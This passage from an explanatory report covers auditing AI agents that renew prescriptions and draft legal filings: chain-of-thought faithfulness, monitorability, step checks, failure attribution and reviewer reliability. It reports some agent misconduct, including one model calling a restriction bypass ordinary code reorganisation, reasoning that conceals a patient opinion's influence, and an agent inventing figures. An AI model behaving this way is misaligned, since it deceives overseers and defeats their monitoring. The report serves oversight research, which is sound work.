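Exam questions may be a poor place to look for faithful reasoning, because a model can answer without written steps if, for example, it already associates silver hair with a particular disease. When a task is too hard to complete without intermediate steps, the model has to write some of them down, so a reader can learn more from the text. Davies and Bearman therefore treat this need for written reasoning as a condition for effective monitoring.

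Much clinical work may not meet that condition. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on real clinical text, using 87 tasks such as extracting information from health records. 82 of the models did worse when told to reason step by step than when they answered directly. The best models did only slightly worse, and even these are now old. The change in scores shows that the written reasoning did affect the answers, but most of the models didn't need it.

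Renewing a prescription mostly means checking a list against a rule, so the agent could probably decide without writing down its reasons. Newer models also depend less on written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more tasks without any chain of thought than earlier models could.

An explanation that omits one influence may still be accurate about the others. The unchanged dose may have contributed to the renewal even if the patient's message did too. Barez and colleagues describe text that leaves out a shortcut as "lossy, not false", and they cite other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. They still regard text that hides the deciding influence as actively misleading. For an auditor, how serious an omission is depends on whether the missing factor led to the harm.

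### Detecting a problem without explaining it

Researchers distinguish faithfulness from monitorability because a reader may be able to detect a problem from a trace that isn't fully faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) show with two case studies that evidence for one does not establish the other.

In the first study, models looked for security flaws in code. When the researchers suppressed a pattern in one model's internal activity that was associated with identifying a flaw, the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the written step reflected something that influenced the answer.

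Monitoring still failed. A jury of three language models was given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. For the same model, the jury's grades matched human experts' grades 42% of the time, while grading everything as correct would have matched them 53% of the time. In one case the jury accepted a detailed but technically impossible account of a memory overflow. The jury's failure therefore doesn't show that the reasoning text was unfaithful.

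In the second study's hint test, the prompt said that an expert, such as a Stanford professor, endorsed a wrong answer. Across 398 questions, 112 answers matched the expert's wrong one. A monitor then classified 22 selected cases without a mistake, using the question, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer. But comparing the final answer with the correct one would have worked just as well, so the test doesn't show that the reasoning helped.

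About 73% of the reasoning texts in this study mentioned the expert, but Li and colleagues could not establish that the mentions reflected how the hint worked inside the model. Seven attempts to locate a compact mechanism failed. They conclude that the monitoring succeeded but left open whether the texts were faithful.

A clinic might likewise have software that reliably flags bad renewals. That would not justify giving a patient the agent's reasoning text as the explanation for her renewal.

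### Tests on agents

Most of these experiments asked a model one question at a time. OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra as an agent that uses tools and writes code. A second model monitored it, seeing the chain of thought, the actions and outputs, or both. Monitors that saw the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only the actions and outputs, so the reasoning text contained useful evidence.

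But Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because its chains of thought were shorter and more often almost empty. When the researchers compared texts of similar length, most of the gap disappeared for the longer ones. Google DeepMind has reported a similar decline in monitorability for Gemini 4 Argon, although Davies and Bearman quote the company's assessment that the model's reasoning is still "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation".

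Length did not explain everything. In a test that added a patient's opinion to health questions, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a reason that appeared independent of it. The renewal agent's omission of the patient's message would be a failure of this kind. In the same test, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. An auditor should therefore read what the agent told the patient as well as its reasoning.

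An agent's choice of words can also make a violation look routine. When Astra could not complete a coding task without breaking a restriction, it often described its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code. GPT-5.6 Sol was more explicit about bypassing the restriction. In another test, the monitor had to judge whether an agent had obtained consent before acting. Long reasoning texts confused it twice, including about whether approval came before the code ran. A prescribing system's timestamps would be better evidence of that order than the agent's account.

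Monitorability also depends on the behaviour being monitored. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the models Beam and GLM-5.3-Flash on public tests from the same suite. Beam scored about 0.90 on a test of deference and GLM-5.3-Flash scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but both scored low on a test of conformity. A vendor's claim that its agent is "monitorable" is therefore incomplete unless the vendor names the behaviour and the monitor.

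Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish some relevant measurements, but none publishes the full set they recommend. None of the agent tests above involved prescribing or court filings, so a hospital or law firm would have to run its own tests.

### What an auditor may infer from a trace

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who draws a conclusion from reasoning text should state what they claim, whether they examined the raw text or a summary, and which links in the argument they tested. The conclusion holds only if evidence supports every link it needs, so if one link is an untested assumption, the conclusion depends on that assumption being true.

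For the lisinopril renewal, this leads to different conclusions from different passages:

| The reasoning text | What the auditor may infer | What requires other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions spironolactone | The model produced the drug's name during the run | Whether the drug was on the list it received, and whether it affected the decision |
| Doesn't mention spironolactone | Very little | Whether the drug was in the input at all |
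| "The interaction check raised no concerns" | The agent gave this as a reason | What the check actually returned |
| "I will skip the interaction check" | The agent may have broken a rule | Whether the tool calls include a check |

The last passage is a more useful lead than a reassuring passage would be, because the auditor can check whether the tool call is missing. The absence of such a passage doesn't show that the agent did nothing wrong.

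The auditor can test whether the patient's message influenced the renewal by replaying the decision with and without the message. Suppose the agent renews in 188 of 200 replays with the message and in 80 of 200 without it. Sampling error aside, at most 80 of the 188 renewals would have happened anyway, so the message was decisive in at least 108 of them, or 57%. If the replays match the original conditions, the message was more likely than not decisive in the original renewal too.

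The auditor should also replay the case with a harmless rewording of the message, to check that the agent isn't simply sensitive to any change in the prompt. The comparison uses only the recorded inputs and the resulting decisions, so it works even if the vendor returned no reasoning text.

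## How can an auditor check individual reasoning steps?

Replaying the lisinopril renewal with and without the patient's message can show whether the message influenced the decision, but not whether the agent's reasons were good. To judge the reasons, the auditor has to test each step in the trace separately. Most of these tests work even if the agent made the decision for reasons other than those it stated.

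### Splitting the trace and choosing a test

One sentence of reasoning can contain several claims. For example, "Blood pressure is well controlled, the dose is unchanged and the interaction check raised no concerns, so renewal is appropriate" contains three statements of fact and an inference. An auditor who judges the sentence as a whole may accept the inference because the facts are true. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes software that avoids this problem by splitting a medical answer into single facts and checking each one against source documents.

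Once the auditor has separated the claims and actions, each kind needs its own test:

| Kind of step | Test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reported fact | Compare it with the source record as it stood then | The text gives a potassium level of 4.2, but the laboratory reported 5.2 |
| Cited authority | Open it and check that it exists, supports the statement and was still valid | The publisher had already replaced the guideline |
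| Calculation | Recompute it and trace each number to its source | The agent calculated a dose from another patient's weight |
| Inference | Ask whether the conclusion follows from the stated facts | "The database lists no interaction, so the combination is safe" |
| Action | Compare it with the permissions and rules in force | The agent sent an order that needed a pharmacist's approval |
| Judgement | None outside expert opinion | The agent decided that a risk was worth taking |

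Strict logic is too demanding a test for most medical inferences, because clinicians often reason from symptoms to the most likely explanation. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) therefore requires only that each inference be clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point. It gives separate scores for factual accuracy, the validity of the steps and completeness. Nobody has yet tested whether different raters would give the same scores.

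*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also rules out hindsight. It counts a step as an error only if the step commits the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence available then, and leads away from any path that could still complete the task. Under this rule, the auditor could not fault the renewal agent for not using a blood test result that came back the next day.

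### The renewal, step by step

Suppose the clinic kept a complete trace, and the other clinic's records never reached its medication list. The auditor applies the tests to all six steps:

| Step | What the trace shows | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm identity | The name and date of birth match | Compare with the registration record | Pass |
| 2. Fetch medication list | Lisinopril is the only drug | Compare with the saved copy of the list | Pass |
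| 3. Check interactions | One drug submitted, no interaction found | Repeat the query on that day's version of the database | Pass |
| 4. Question the patient | She reports no side effects | Compare with the transcript and the clinic's script | Pass |
| 5. Decide | Blood pressure controlled, dose unchanged, no interaction, so renew | Check each fact, then the inference | Pass |
| 6. Send the order | Same drug and dose as before | Compare with the agent's permissions and the pharmacy's copy | Pass |

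All six steps pass, but the patient is still taking spironolactone. The agent's mistake was not checking any other source for drugs that other doctors had prescribed. It fetched the clinic's own list accurately, and the later steps all relied on that list.

To find such an omission, the auditor can first list what a careful prescriber would have looked up, and only then read the trace to check for each item. For lisinopril, the list would include current drugs from every prescriber and recent potassium and kidney results. Here the trace lacks both the drugs from other prescribers and the potassium result. Asking the pharmacy for its dispensing records might reveal the spironolactone, but whether the agent was at fault still depends on whether it had access to those records.

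*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run with a similar gap. An agent had to find two numbers in a YouTube video and invented them instead. Checks of the individual steps caught a badly formed tool call and the invented numbers, but only a review of the whole run caught the agent's failure to retrieve any relevant evidence.

The auditor's list should start with the items that could hurt the patient if missed. In one comparison covered by the review from Jiang and colleagues, language models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria in five difficult clinical scenarios, but only 32% to 42% of the criteria that doctors considered essential for safety. An unweighted count of correct steps could hide such omissions.

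### A legal proposition with a misgrounded citation

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health misinformation, separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the intended use. A citation is misgrounded if its source is real but does not support the statement attached to it. In law, adequacy includes whether a decision is still good law and whether it binds the court.

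Suppose a legal agent drafts a request for the other side's exchanges with an AI tool. It writes, "Conversations with an AI system are never privileged," and cites *United States v. Heppner*, the February 2026 ruling about a fraud defendant's use of Claude. The auditor checks the proposition in order:

1. The case exists, and the court and date are correct.
2. The ruling does not support the word "never". It turned on the facts, including the chatbot's privacy terms and the lack of any instruction from the defendant's lawyers.
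3. The ruling does not bind other courts, and a Michigan court reached the opposite result in the same month. The auditor also has to look the case up in a citator, a database of how later decisions have treated it, as the citator stood on the filing date.
4. The conclusion does not follow. In this invented dispute, the other side's lawyers ran their own agent under a confidential contract, so the facts differ on the points that mattered in *Heppner*.

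A supported claim would be that one federal court declined to protect a defendant's exchanges with a public chatbot that his lawyers had not told him to use. This claim is much less useful to the client, which may be why a drafter would overstate it.

Software that only looks up case names would approve the original sentence. A superficial correction can also leave the error in place. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a Delaware dispute in which a lawyer, after a complaint about invented quotations, removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of real cases.

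### Steps with no external test

An auditor can't check some steps against a record, a source or a calculation. If the renewal agent had accounted for the spironolactone, it would have had to weigh the risk of high potassium against the risk of leaving the patient without her blood-pressure drug. One doctor might renew the drug and order a blood test, while another might wait for the test before renewing. Jiang and colleagues note that more than one treatment plan is often defensible.

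Predicting a court's decision is similar. An agent's forecast that a client had a 70% chance of winning could be sound even if the client lost. An auditor with hundreds of forecasts could check whether clients given a 70% chance won about 70% of the time, but that would give little evidence about whether this client's forecast was sound. An agent's judgment of a patient's account is hard to check for another reason. The auditor can confirm from a transcript that the patient denied taking other drugs, but not whether the agent should have believed her.

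The auditor can still check the facts behind such a judgement and whether the agent considered the main alternatives. The judgement itself can only be compared with what experts would say, and because experts disagree, there is a limit to how well anyone can measure a checker's accuracy.

Suppose two experts each give the right verdict on 90% of yes-or-no questions and err independently. They agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. A perfect checker would match either expert only 90% of the time, and nobody could tell from the scores that the other 10% were the expert's errors. When two answers are both defensible, the checker has no single right verdict to match.

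Better instructions can increase agreement between raters. Jiang and colleagues report that IDEA, a tool for scoring the reasoning in doctors' notes on patients, had an inter-rater reliability of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means that none of the variation in scores comes from the raters. A revised version reached 0.84. Both figures are for notes written by people, so raters could disagree more or less about an agent's reasoning.

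### Automated citation checks

Opening every source takes time, so researchers have automated the checking. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, which generates medical questions, collects a model's answers with their sources, splits the answers into statements and has a language model judge whether the sources support each one. Its preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), covered 1,200 questions and five models. GPT-4, as the judge, agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

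At least half of the answers contained a statement that the cited sources did not support. Even when GPT-4 could search the web, its sources did not support about 30% of its individual statements. These models are old, but the method shows why a working link is weak evidence. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) similarly warns that research agents' reports can contain factual errors even when the links work and the sources are on topic.

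In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and Surani ran the first preregistered test of commercial AI legal research tools, fixing their plan before seeing the results. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. Tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search legal databases before answering, hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 used as a general chatbot. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" citations. The vendors have since changed their products, so these figures may not apply to the current versions.

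Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested whether newer models could make checking easier. They gave 14 models the relevant sections of four heart and diabetes guidelines and asked 222 synthetic clinical questions. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. A program checked that the quotation appeared in the guideline, and a language model judged whether it fully supported the claim. Results for five of the models were:

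| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotation fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Most models could quote accurately but often quoted too little. For example, a claim might give a drug and a blood-pressure target while the quotation mentions only the drug. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. If a quotation doesn't support a claim, an auditor should therefore look further in the source before calling the claim false.

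The test covered only an easy case, in which the models had the right material and that material contained an answer to every question. It also did not measure whether the guideline suited a particular patient.

### Invalid steps behind correct answers

A correct answer doesn't show that the steps before it are valid. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how often correct answers follow invalid steps. They used computer-generated school maths problems whose generator records which quantities each step needs. A program can then check that a reasoning trace defines each quantity before using it, takes the right inputs at each step, gets the arithmetic right and ends with the required quantity.

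The researchers trained small language models from scratch on valid solutions with up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems. The results for one model, with 4,096 problems at each length, were:

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

On problems with 23 operations, 750 correct answers came with invalid traces. Just over half of those traces passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. Nearly all of these used the wrong input. In one problem, for example, a marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands, so a trace that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands per manatee still gets the right sum.

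An auditor who only recomputed the sum would miss this. Similarly, a correctly calculated drug dose may use a weight from another patient's record that happens to match the right patient's weight. The error would not harm this patient but could harm the next one.

Puduppully and colleagues caution against applying their percentages to leading models, because they tested only tiny models on artificial problems. Their checker also does not check which operation combines the inputs, so it can accept a trace that adds when it should multiply. Still, the traces became less reliable on harder problems, even though the models were trained only on valid traces and had no incentive to hide anything. A hospital that has verified its agent's reasoning on routine renewals should not assume it will be as sound for a patient with ten drugs and failing kidneys.

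### Finding the faulty step in a long trace

If a trace has hundreds of steps, an auditor may want software to suggest where to look first. Researchers test such software on failed runs in which people have marked the step that caused the failure. *ReCast* (2026) defines this root cause as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, though other steps may contain errors too.

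Early results were poor. On Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs, the best original methods named the right step in 25.5% of the shorter runs and 8.8% of the longer ones. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) points out that always naming the last step would have been right in about 12% of the longer runs. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces from research and coding agents. The best model scored only 11% when it had to identify both an error's location and its type.

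Newer models do better on Who&When. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report these results:

| Model | Right step, runs averaging 9 steps | Right step, runs averaging 29 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |

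The percentages for the longer runs appear to rest on only 28 runs, so the differences between models there mean little.

Zheng and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity can reveal more than its answer. With ordinary prompts, a small open model, Qwen 7B, named the right step in at most 14% of the shorter runs. A simple classifier reading the model's activations found it in 48%. The comparison is uneven because the classifier was trained on labeled runs. The method also works only on models whose weights the auditor can access.

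Mistakes in longer runs remain difficult to locate. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in coding and computer-use runs of 20 to 200 steps. The highest success rates were 26.8% for coding and 32.3% for computer use. A much smaller model that they trained for the task did better than all six, which suggests that training can improve this skill. Its training data came from coding and computer use. The model also worked on scientific tasks, but nobody tested it on prescriptions or legal briefs.

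*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. The best of five existing methods found the step where the error began in 13.2% of them. The paper's own method reached 24.1% by retrieving the earlier instruction behind each suspicious step and checking whether it already contained the error. An auditor of the renewal needs to do the same, because the interaction check looks suspicious for missing spironolactone but only processed the incomplete list it received. All the methods ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a stronger one might raise the scores.

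People also disagree about which step was faulty. When two annotators marked the same run for *LongRCA Bench*, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Annotators agreed much more often on the shorter runs that Rahman and colleagues used. *Who&When Pro* avoids relying on annotators' opinions by replaying successful runs up to a chosen point and then injecting a failure, which produced 12,326 runs with a known cause. These planted errors may be easier or harder to find than errors an agent makes by itself.

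Some failures have no faulty step to find. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failed runs by customer-service agents and looked for the first action that made the goal unreachable. They found one in only 66 runs, or 11.1%. In most of the others, the agent stopped before finishing the task. By convention, the benchmark then labels the point where the agent gave up as the faulty step, and that point is usually near the end. A rule that always names the last step therefore matched the label in 67% to 96% of cases in three of the test sets. A vendor's accuracy figure for finding faulty steps means little unless the vendor also reports how well this rule does.

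How an auditor uses a model can matter as much as which model they choose. Madvil and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look for errors in the TRAIL traces. When it read each trace as a whole, annotators had also marked 29% of the places it flagged in the research traces and 7% in the coding traces. When it examined the steps separately within their system, the figures rose to 82% and 86%. This measure doesn't show how many errors the system missed, and the researchers work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software. Their result still supports splitting the trace before checking it, along with a separate review of the whole run for omissions.

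### How errors and false alarms add up

Even a small error rate per step makes an error likely over a long run. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 20 steps is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Over 156 steps, the average length in *LongRCA Bench*, it is about 96%. To have a 95% chance of 20 correct steps, each step would have to be about 99.7% reliable.

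Real errors cluster. Rahman and colleagues found that a wrong step makes the next one 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong. If 2% of all steps are wrong and a wrong step makes the next one 12 times likelier to be wrong, about 28% of 20-step runs contain at least one error, compared with 33% if errors were independent. The affected runs contain more errors each. An error doesn't always ruin the result, since agents in that study still completed the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake.

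An automatic checker adds errors of its own. Suppose it catches 80% of wrong steps and wrongly flags 5% of right ones. In 1,000 steps, of which 20 are wrong, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Right steps | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms, or about 25%, are correct, because right steps far outnumber wrong ones. If the errors and the checker's mistakes are independent, about 74% of 20-step runs would set off at least one alarm. The checker is still informative, since about 8% of the runs with no alarm would contain an error, compared with 33% of all runs.

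Reducing false alarms would help more than catching the last few errors. If the checker flagged only 1% of correct steps, 62% of the steps it flagged would be wrong. If it caught every wrong step but still flagged 5% of correct ones, only 29% of the steps it flagged would be wrong.

The same problem affects monitors that judge whole runs. Naagarajan and Streif set their monitor to wrongly flag 10% of successful runs. They calculated that 25% of its alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and only 6% if 1% failed. They recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first. They also recommend keeping its alarms in the audit record, because an operator could otherwise use the monitor to find failed runs and quietly discard them.

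## How reliable are human reviewers, and how many decisions must they see?

An automatic checker can help people choose which runs to read first, but a person usually has to judge whether the agent was at fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues in which 74% of 86 deployed agent systems relied primarily on human evaluation. The value of that evaluation depends on how often reviewers recognise an error and how many of the agent's decisions they see.

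### Judging a decision by its result

Suppose the lisinopril patient ends up in hospital with a dangerously high potassium level, and the clinic asks a physician to review the renewal. Hindsight bias makes a result seem more predictable than it was, so the physician may think anyone would have suspected a second drug. Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly, even if the reviewer accepts that nobody could have foreseen the result. The same physician might have approved the renewal if the patient's potassium had stayed normal.

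Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, measured how much the permanence of an injury affects reviewers' judgments of the care. They wrote a second version of 21 cases of harm under anaesthesia, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. Making the injury permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and making it temporary raised the share by 28. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

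Every version ended in some injury, so the gap between care that ended badly and care that ended well could be even larger. A law firm probably faces the same problem when it reviews an agent's advice to reject a settlement offer after the client has lost at trial.

### How often reviewers agree

Reviewers who know the same outcome still disagree with one another. For *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors* (2001), Hayward and Hofer had 14 trained internists carry out 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the reviewers thought optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and rated 6% as probably or definitely preventable. But when one reviewer gave a death either of those ratings, the next reviewer had a 16% chance of agreeing and an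 18% chance of calling it definitely not preventable. After adjusting for this disagreement and for how ill the patients already were, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived another three months in good cognitive health with optimal care.

A critic in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2001) suspected that some of the reviewers wanted to show that medical error was less common than the public believed. The critic also noted that the reviewers' figure of 6% was close to the 8% in an earlier large study. Two groups of reviewers can therefore reach similar totals even if they would disagree about which deaths to count.

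Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, had four physicians rate each of 480 deaths in Ottawa from 0 (not preventable) to 100. The physicians worked from summaries that already listed everything that could have gone better in the patient's care, yet the reliability of a single rating was only 0.14 out of a possible 1. Using a statistical model, the researchers placed 8.4% of the deaths in a group they labelled "possibly preventable", and a single reviewer recognised only about 25% of these. The 25% figure depends on the model, and Kobewka and colleagues doubt that all the deaths in the group were preventable, so reviewers may have missed fewer preventable deaths than it suggests.

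When errors are rare, reviewers' false alarms can outnumber the real errors, just as an automatic checker's can. A clinic that relies on one review per decision could therefore overestimate its agent's error rate several times over and still miss some real errors.

Malpractice experts have the same difficulty. In *Variation in Expert Opinion in Medical Malpractice Review*, pairs of anaesthetists independently judged the care in 103 claims and agreed on 62% of them, compared with the roughly 50% expected if each had tossed a coin.

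### Blinding, extra reviewers and written criteria

The most direct remedy for outcome bias is to hide the outcome from reviewers. The clinic would give the physician the record up to the moment the agent sent the order, and nothing about the hospital admission. In Caplan and colleagues' study, the two versions of a case differed only in outcome, so hiding it should remove the shift in ratings. Warning reviewers about the bias seems to help much less.

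A reviewer who isn't told the outcome may still guess that the clinic chose a case because something went wrong. Kobewka and colleagues could not hide the outcome, because every patient in their study had died. To make guessing harder, a clinic can mix in renewals that ended well without telling the reviewer which ones they are. An agent's trace may also be easier to cut off at the right point than a patient's chart, because every entry in the trace has a time.

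Adding reviewers reduces the effect of individual opinion. If a single review has reliability ρ, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies of preventable deaths in hospital. They measured agreement between reviewers with kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for a single review of a death ranged from 0.10 to 0.50. They calculate that at 0.35, a hospital would need 8 to 17 reviews of the same case before it could confidently impose a sanction or change its procedures. With a single-review reliability of 0.35, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.52 for two reviews, 0.81 for eight and 0.90 for 17.

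Kobewka and colleagues report a higher reliability, 0.68 for four reviewers. The formula predicts only 0.39 from their single-reviewer figure of 0.14, so the two reported figures probably rest on different assumptions, and 0.68 may be too optimistic. The formula also requires the reviewers to judge separately. An earlier study that Kobewka and colleagues cite found that discussion between reviewers did not make reviews more reliable.

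It is impractical for a clinic to ask 17 physicians about every renewal. A more practical option is to give reviewers written criteria, such as "Did the agent look for a potassium result from the past year?" When several reviewers at nine English hospitals read the same patient notes, the reliability of their overall judgements was 0.46 to 0.52, while that of scores based on explicit criteria was 0.61 to 0.88. But criteria cover only what their writers thought of, so a reviewer should still judge the case as a whole afterwards.

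The evidence for training reviewers is weaker. *Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training* describes a trial with physicians who check medical reports on people's capacity to work. Those with standardised training agreed on the main criterion 60.2% of the time, compared with 40.2% for the others. The trial used few reports, so the margin of error was 21.3 points and the 20-point difference could be due to chance.

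### Reviewers who see the AI's answer

Reviewers usually read an agent's decision, and often a fluent explanation of it, before forming their own opinion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The size of the effect may not carry over to practice, because the suggestions did not come from a real AI and few hospitals would keep a tool that was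 wrong 30% of the time.

Other experiments asked people to check an AI's work. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the errors (55% of the largest but only 29% of the smallest) and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. Many missed the defect but were highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed it.

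A better display of an agent's trace may not make reviewers more accurate. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reading an agent's list of steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

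Telling reviewers where to be suspicious has worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians assessed six invented patients with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The treatment group was told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and saw a traffic light beside each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A green light could still mislead a physician if all the models missed the same thing, such as a drug left out of the record.

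People who judge a doctor afterwards may also treat the AI's answer as a standard. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. In one case a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the verdicts differed:

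| What the mock jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and a stated share of its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The jurors had some reason for their judgment, since a radiologist who overrules a warning arguably has more to explain. How the radiologist used the AI also mattered. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment with 282 mock jurors in which the AI always flagged the scan. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan only after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

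In both experiments the AI's flag was correct. A radiologist who overrules a false alarm doesn't get sued, so doctors learn mainly that disagreeing with the AI is risky. A pharmacist's approval of the agent's renewal is therefore weaker evidence for an auditor than an independent opinion would be. The auditor can avoid the same influence by giving a reviewer the patient's information and recording what the reviewer would have done before showing what the agent did.

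### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers check n randomly chosen renewals and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the largest p that would still produce that result at least 5% of the time. It is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is about 1% after 300 reviews without an error and about 0.1% after 3,000.

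This bound assumes that the reviewers recognise every error. If they catch only a share r, it becomes 3/(n r). With r = 60%, 3,000 reviews that find no errors rule out an error rate above about 0.17%. With the 25% that Kobewka and colleagues estimated, they rule out only a rate above 0.4%, which would mean four errors a day at 1,000 renewals a day.

### How many errors occur before someone finds one

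A clinic also wants to know how long an error can go on before anyone notices. If reviewers see a random fraction f of decisions and catch a share r of the errors among them, each error has a probability f r of coming to light. On average, the number of errors up to and including the first detected one is then

1 / (f r).

If the clinic reviews 5% of its renewals and its reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see, each error has a 3% chance of being caught (0.05 × 0.6), and the first one caught is, on average, about the 33rd. At 1,000 renewals a day and one error per thousand, that takes about 33 days, by which time the reviewers have read about 1,650 renewals.

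The number of errors before the first detection can differ widely from the average. There is an even chance of a detection within the first 23 errors, but a 5% chance that the first 98 all go unnoticed. Catching one error doesn't reveal the others. Random review by itself finds only 3% of them, so the clinic has to look for the rest.

A more common error would be detected sooner, but only after the same number of patients had received a wrong order. If one renewal in 100 were wrong instead of one in 1,000, the first detection would come after about three days instead of 33.

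The table gives the average for other values. The 44% catch rate comes from *EduPanel*, a paper on teaching videos, and may not hold for prescriptions.

| Share of decisions reviewed | Reviewers catch 25% | Reviewers catch 44% | Reviewers catch 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 errors | 227 errors | 167 errors |
| 5% | 80 errors | 45 errors | 33 errors |
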